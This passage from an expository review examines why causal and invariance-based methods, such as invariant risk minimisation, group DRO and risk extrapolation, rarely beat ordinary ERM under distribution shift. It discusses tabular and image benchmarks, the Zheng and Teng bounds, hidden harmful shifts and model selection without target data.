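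Five methods that search for stable relations, including invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation, were tested on the eight tasks that had enough training environments. None improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction, another such method, returned any causes in only one of the six tasks where it ran.

The test is better evidence about choosing inputs by causal knowledge than about the min-max theorem, which requires all the direct causes and no hidden common causes. For hospital mortality, the causal set contained 5 of 7,491 inputs, and those five almost certainly leave out some causes of death in a hospital. Each task also had a single set of new environments, so the test could not measure a worst case over many shifts. Nastl and Hardt accept that their results don't contradict the theory, but they argue that its assumptions rarely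 hold in such data and that advocates of causal methods should now supply real datasets where the methods succeed.

They suggest a possible explanation, which is that if every environment is a reweighting of every other, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true under covariate shift, where the weights depend only on the inputs. It can fail if the weights also depend on the outcome. For example, if 60% of cases are positive, doubling the weight of the negative cases reduces the share of positives to 43%, which changes the best prediction from positive to negative. The argument still holds for conditional shifts that are mild enough not to change which outcome is more probable.

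### Specialised methods against ordinary training

Similar results had appeared in image classification years earlier. Using DomainBed, released in 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many methods under the same tuning procedure and found that none systematically beat carefully tuned ERM. Group DRO and invariant risk minimisation also generally failed to improve on ERM in WILDS, a benchmark from the same period with shifts from real applications such as wildlife cameras and tumour images. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) objected that such comparisons do not show why a method fails, and proposed splitting its error into separate components.

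A table in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compares models that classified pictures in four styles: art, clip art, product photographs and ordinary photographs.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 60.6% |
| Group DRO | 60.6% |
| Risk extrapolation | 59.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 58.0% |
| CORAL | 62.4% |

CORAL trains features to have similar means and covariances in every environment. It is neither a min-max method nor a search for a stable conditional distribution. Group DRO's large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA were on the worst of several known groups, and such gains may not show up in an average over whole environments.

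Many of these image models start from a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Pretraining may make ordinary training more robust, but Olawale Salaudeen, an MIT researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, warns against assuming that very large datasets guarantee accurate predictions in use. For tabular data, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses a language model to represent the rows. As its title suggests, it adapts the predictor to the target, so it does not solve the problem of predicting well without target data.

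### When training environments differ strongly

ERM may do well because the training environments already contain enough variation. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that ERM approaches a stable predictor when these environments differ strongly. They start from a system close to the worked example:

Y = γX1 + e,  X2 = Y + n,

where e has variance b and n has variance c. Least squares gives X1 the coefficient γc/(b + c) and X2 the coefficient b/(b + c). So if c is much larger than b, the result is close to the causal predictor.

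Their simulations set b to 1 and compare three environments, where c is 1, 2 and 3, with thirty environments, where c runs from 1 to 30. The coefficient of X2 in pooled least squares is 1/(1 + average c), so it depends on how noisy X2 is on average. It is 0.33 for the three environments and 0.06 for the thirty. A single environment with c = 15.5 would also give 0.06, without any shift. Two environments with c = 0.01 and c = 1 differ greatly, yet the coefficient is 0.66.

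The claim holds up better when the link between Y and X2 varies. The table uses the original worked example, with pairs of training environments in which *a* always averages 1.

| Training values of a | Pooled least squares | MSE at a = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.6X1 + 0.4X2 | 7.56 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.75X1 + 0.25X2 | 4.13 |
| −1 and 3 | 0.9X1 + 0.1X2 | 1.86 |

As the relationship between X2 and the outcome varies more across environments, least squares gives X2 less weight, and its error gets closer to the stable predictor's MSE of 1.

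One of the paper's general propositions concludes that ERM's solution is invariant if the inputs include all the direct causes, their linear effect on the outcome never changes, and no confounders or mediators interfere. The worked example seems to meet these conditions, but least squares fitted to the pooled data for *a* = 0.5 and *a* = 1.5 has an MSE of 0.84 in one environment and 0.36 in the other. The proposition also needs to require that no input is an effect of the outcome.

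Zheng and Teng also give a bound for E environments with noise-free labels, where the KL divergence between any two is at most α and E is at least 2e^α + 1. The share of environments in which an estimate is wrong by ε or more is then supposed to be at most

1 − (α + log 2)/log(E − 1) + √(log(1/δ)/(2E)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. A second bound allows some label noise in binary classification. As stated, the noise-free bound can't be right, because it applies to any estimate whatsoever. For 1,001 environments and α = log 500, it comes to about 4% at δ = 0.05, but a classifier that always gives the wrong label is wrong in every environment. Besides, α is only an upper limit on the shift, and identical environments satisfy it too.

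The experiments give the idea some support. The task is to classify coloured digits, and 25% of the labels are wrong at random, so a classifier that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy. The colour does not match the label in 10% of cases in one training environment, either 20% or 50% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

| Disagreement in training | ERM, test | Invariant risk minimisation, test |
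|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 28.3% | 15.2% |
| 10% and 50% | 49.5% | 57.4% |

A larger difference between the training environments helped both methods, but it helped invariant risk minimisation more. ERM still did no better than random guessing. The change also lowered colour's overall reliability from 85% to 70%, so the effects of average reliability and shift are again hard to separate. Zheng and Teng tested only synthetic data, and they acknowledge that few real situations satisfy their causal assumption.

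### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

ERM may also succeed because the benchmarks lack the shifts that stable predictors are designed to handle. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, derive a condition for a useful test. The non-causal correlations must reverse in the new environment, or at least become much weaker relative to the noise. In such a test, accuracy in the training environment does not strongly predict accuracy in the new one.

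*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* concludes that many popular benchmarks lack harmful shifts of this kind. ERM often has the highest accuracy on them, and models that do better in training usually do better in the new environment too. On this reading, ERM does best because using every correlation is the right strategy for these datasets.

Averaging can also hide harmful shifts in the test data. Suppose 60% of test cases resemble the training data and a misleading correlation reverses in the other 40%. One model is right on 80% of the ordinary cases and 50% of the reversed ones. A second model relies more on the correlation and is right on 90% and 40%. The second model has the higher average accuracy, 70% against 68%, although it does worse on the reversed cases.

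Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for such cases. They found subsets, some containing more than half of the standard test cases, on which models that were more accurate in the training environment were less accurate. Such a search will find some subsets by chance, so it matters that some were this large and that their members share recognisable features. The search requires test cases from the new environment, and it does not by itself show that a stable predictor would do better on these subsets.

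The tabular study complicates this explanation. Liu and colleagues found large conditional shifts in ordinary survey data, some of it similar to the data in Nastl and Hardt's tasks. But many of these shifts may come from causes missing from the data. In that case P(Y | recorded causes) changes as well, and a predictor based on the recorded causes has no guarantee. Nastl and Hardt mention more promising cases, including pneumonia deaths outside hospital and hospital mortality after a change in the clinical information system.

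### Were the inputs in the wrong class?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), Machlanski, Riley and colleagues re-examined three of the tasks where using only causal inputs did worst relative to using all inputs. Many inputs in the causal or arguably causal sets, such as race and place of birth for income or age for public health insurance, had the largest conditional shifts, while many non-causal inputs hardly shifted. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the classification was wrong or hidden variables affected both the inputs and the outcome. In either case, the causal sets lacked the stable conditional distribution that the theory requires.

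This is good evidence that those sets are unstable, but it does not establish the cause. The plots give one value per input. The relation between income and age alone can change between states because education differs, even if the distribution of income given all its causes is the same.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated an outcome with one stable input and several others whose coefficients were all multiplied by a factor s. Of the models trained at s = 1, the one with all inputs predicted better when s stayed at 1, and the one with only the stable input predicted better at s = −1. If the inputs are independent with mean zero, the error from the shift is proportional to (1 − s)² for the model with all inputs and to s² for the model with only the stable input, so the stable input alone predicts better only when s is below one half. The simulation confirms that the size of the shift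 matters, but it doesn't measure how often real shifts are that large.

Nastl and Hardt had already checked for some mistakes in their classification. They removed one causal input at a time, added one input at a time to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. No subset significantly beat the full set, except for a few in one task. In that task, which predicts whether a student answers a question correctly, leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in new environments, though the skill is clearly a cause. These checks are quite thorough for a task with 7 inputs, which has only 128 subsets, but a task with 54 inputs has about 18 quadrillion, so 500 random ones could easily miss a useful stable set. The checks therefore make it unlikely that a single misclassified input explains the results, but several misclassified inputs or a missing cause still could.

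### Tuning without target data

Researchers usually choose the settings for each method in these comparisons by keeping the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. This can favour unstable predictors, because using unstable inputs raises that accuracy. The chosen settings may then make a robust method behave almost like ERM.

Liu and colleagues tested this explanation on income prediction in California and Puerto Rico. Using only Californian data, they selected models by average accuracy, by the smallest gap between subgroups or by the accuracy of the worst subgroup, and the three rules gave similar results. Selecting with a small labelled sample from Puerto Rico substantially improved DRO. It also improved tree ensembles, so better tuning does not necessarily make DRO outperform them. Nastl and Hardt tuned only on the training environments and did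 not test this explanation.

Tests that use target labels to choose settings make robust methods look better than they would in real use. The best results in the gene-perturbation experiments, for example, depended on settings chosen with the test environments. If a user has a small labelled sample from the target, a robust method that uses it should be compared with other methods that use the same sample, such as adding those rows to the training data. Liu and colleagues found that even 250 labelled rows helped more when they came from the part of the population where the relation had changed most.

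Other rules need no target data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) selects models by whether their features satisfy certain conditional independences across the training environments. This worked better than selecting by validation accuracy. The paper's training method had the best accuracy in the worst environment, but its average accuracy was only competitive. *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* splits the available data into two parts that differ as much as possible in chosen summary statistics, and uses one part as a stand-in for the unknown target.

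In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) attribute part of neural networks' failure on data that change over time to how users split the data between training and validation. A random split puts rows from the same weeks in both sets, so a model can score well in validation by relying on patterns that may no longer hold when it is used.
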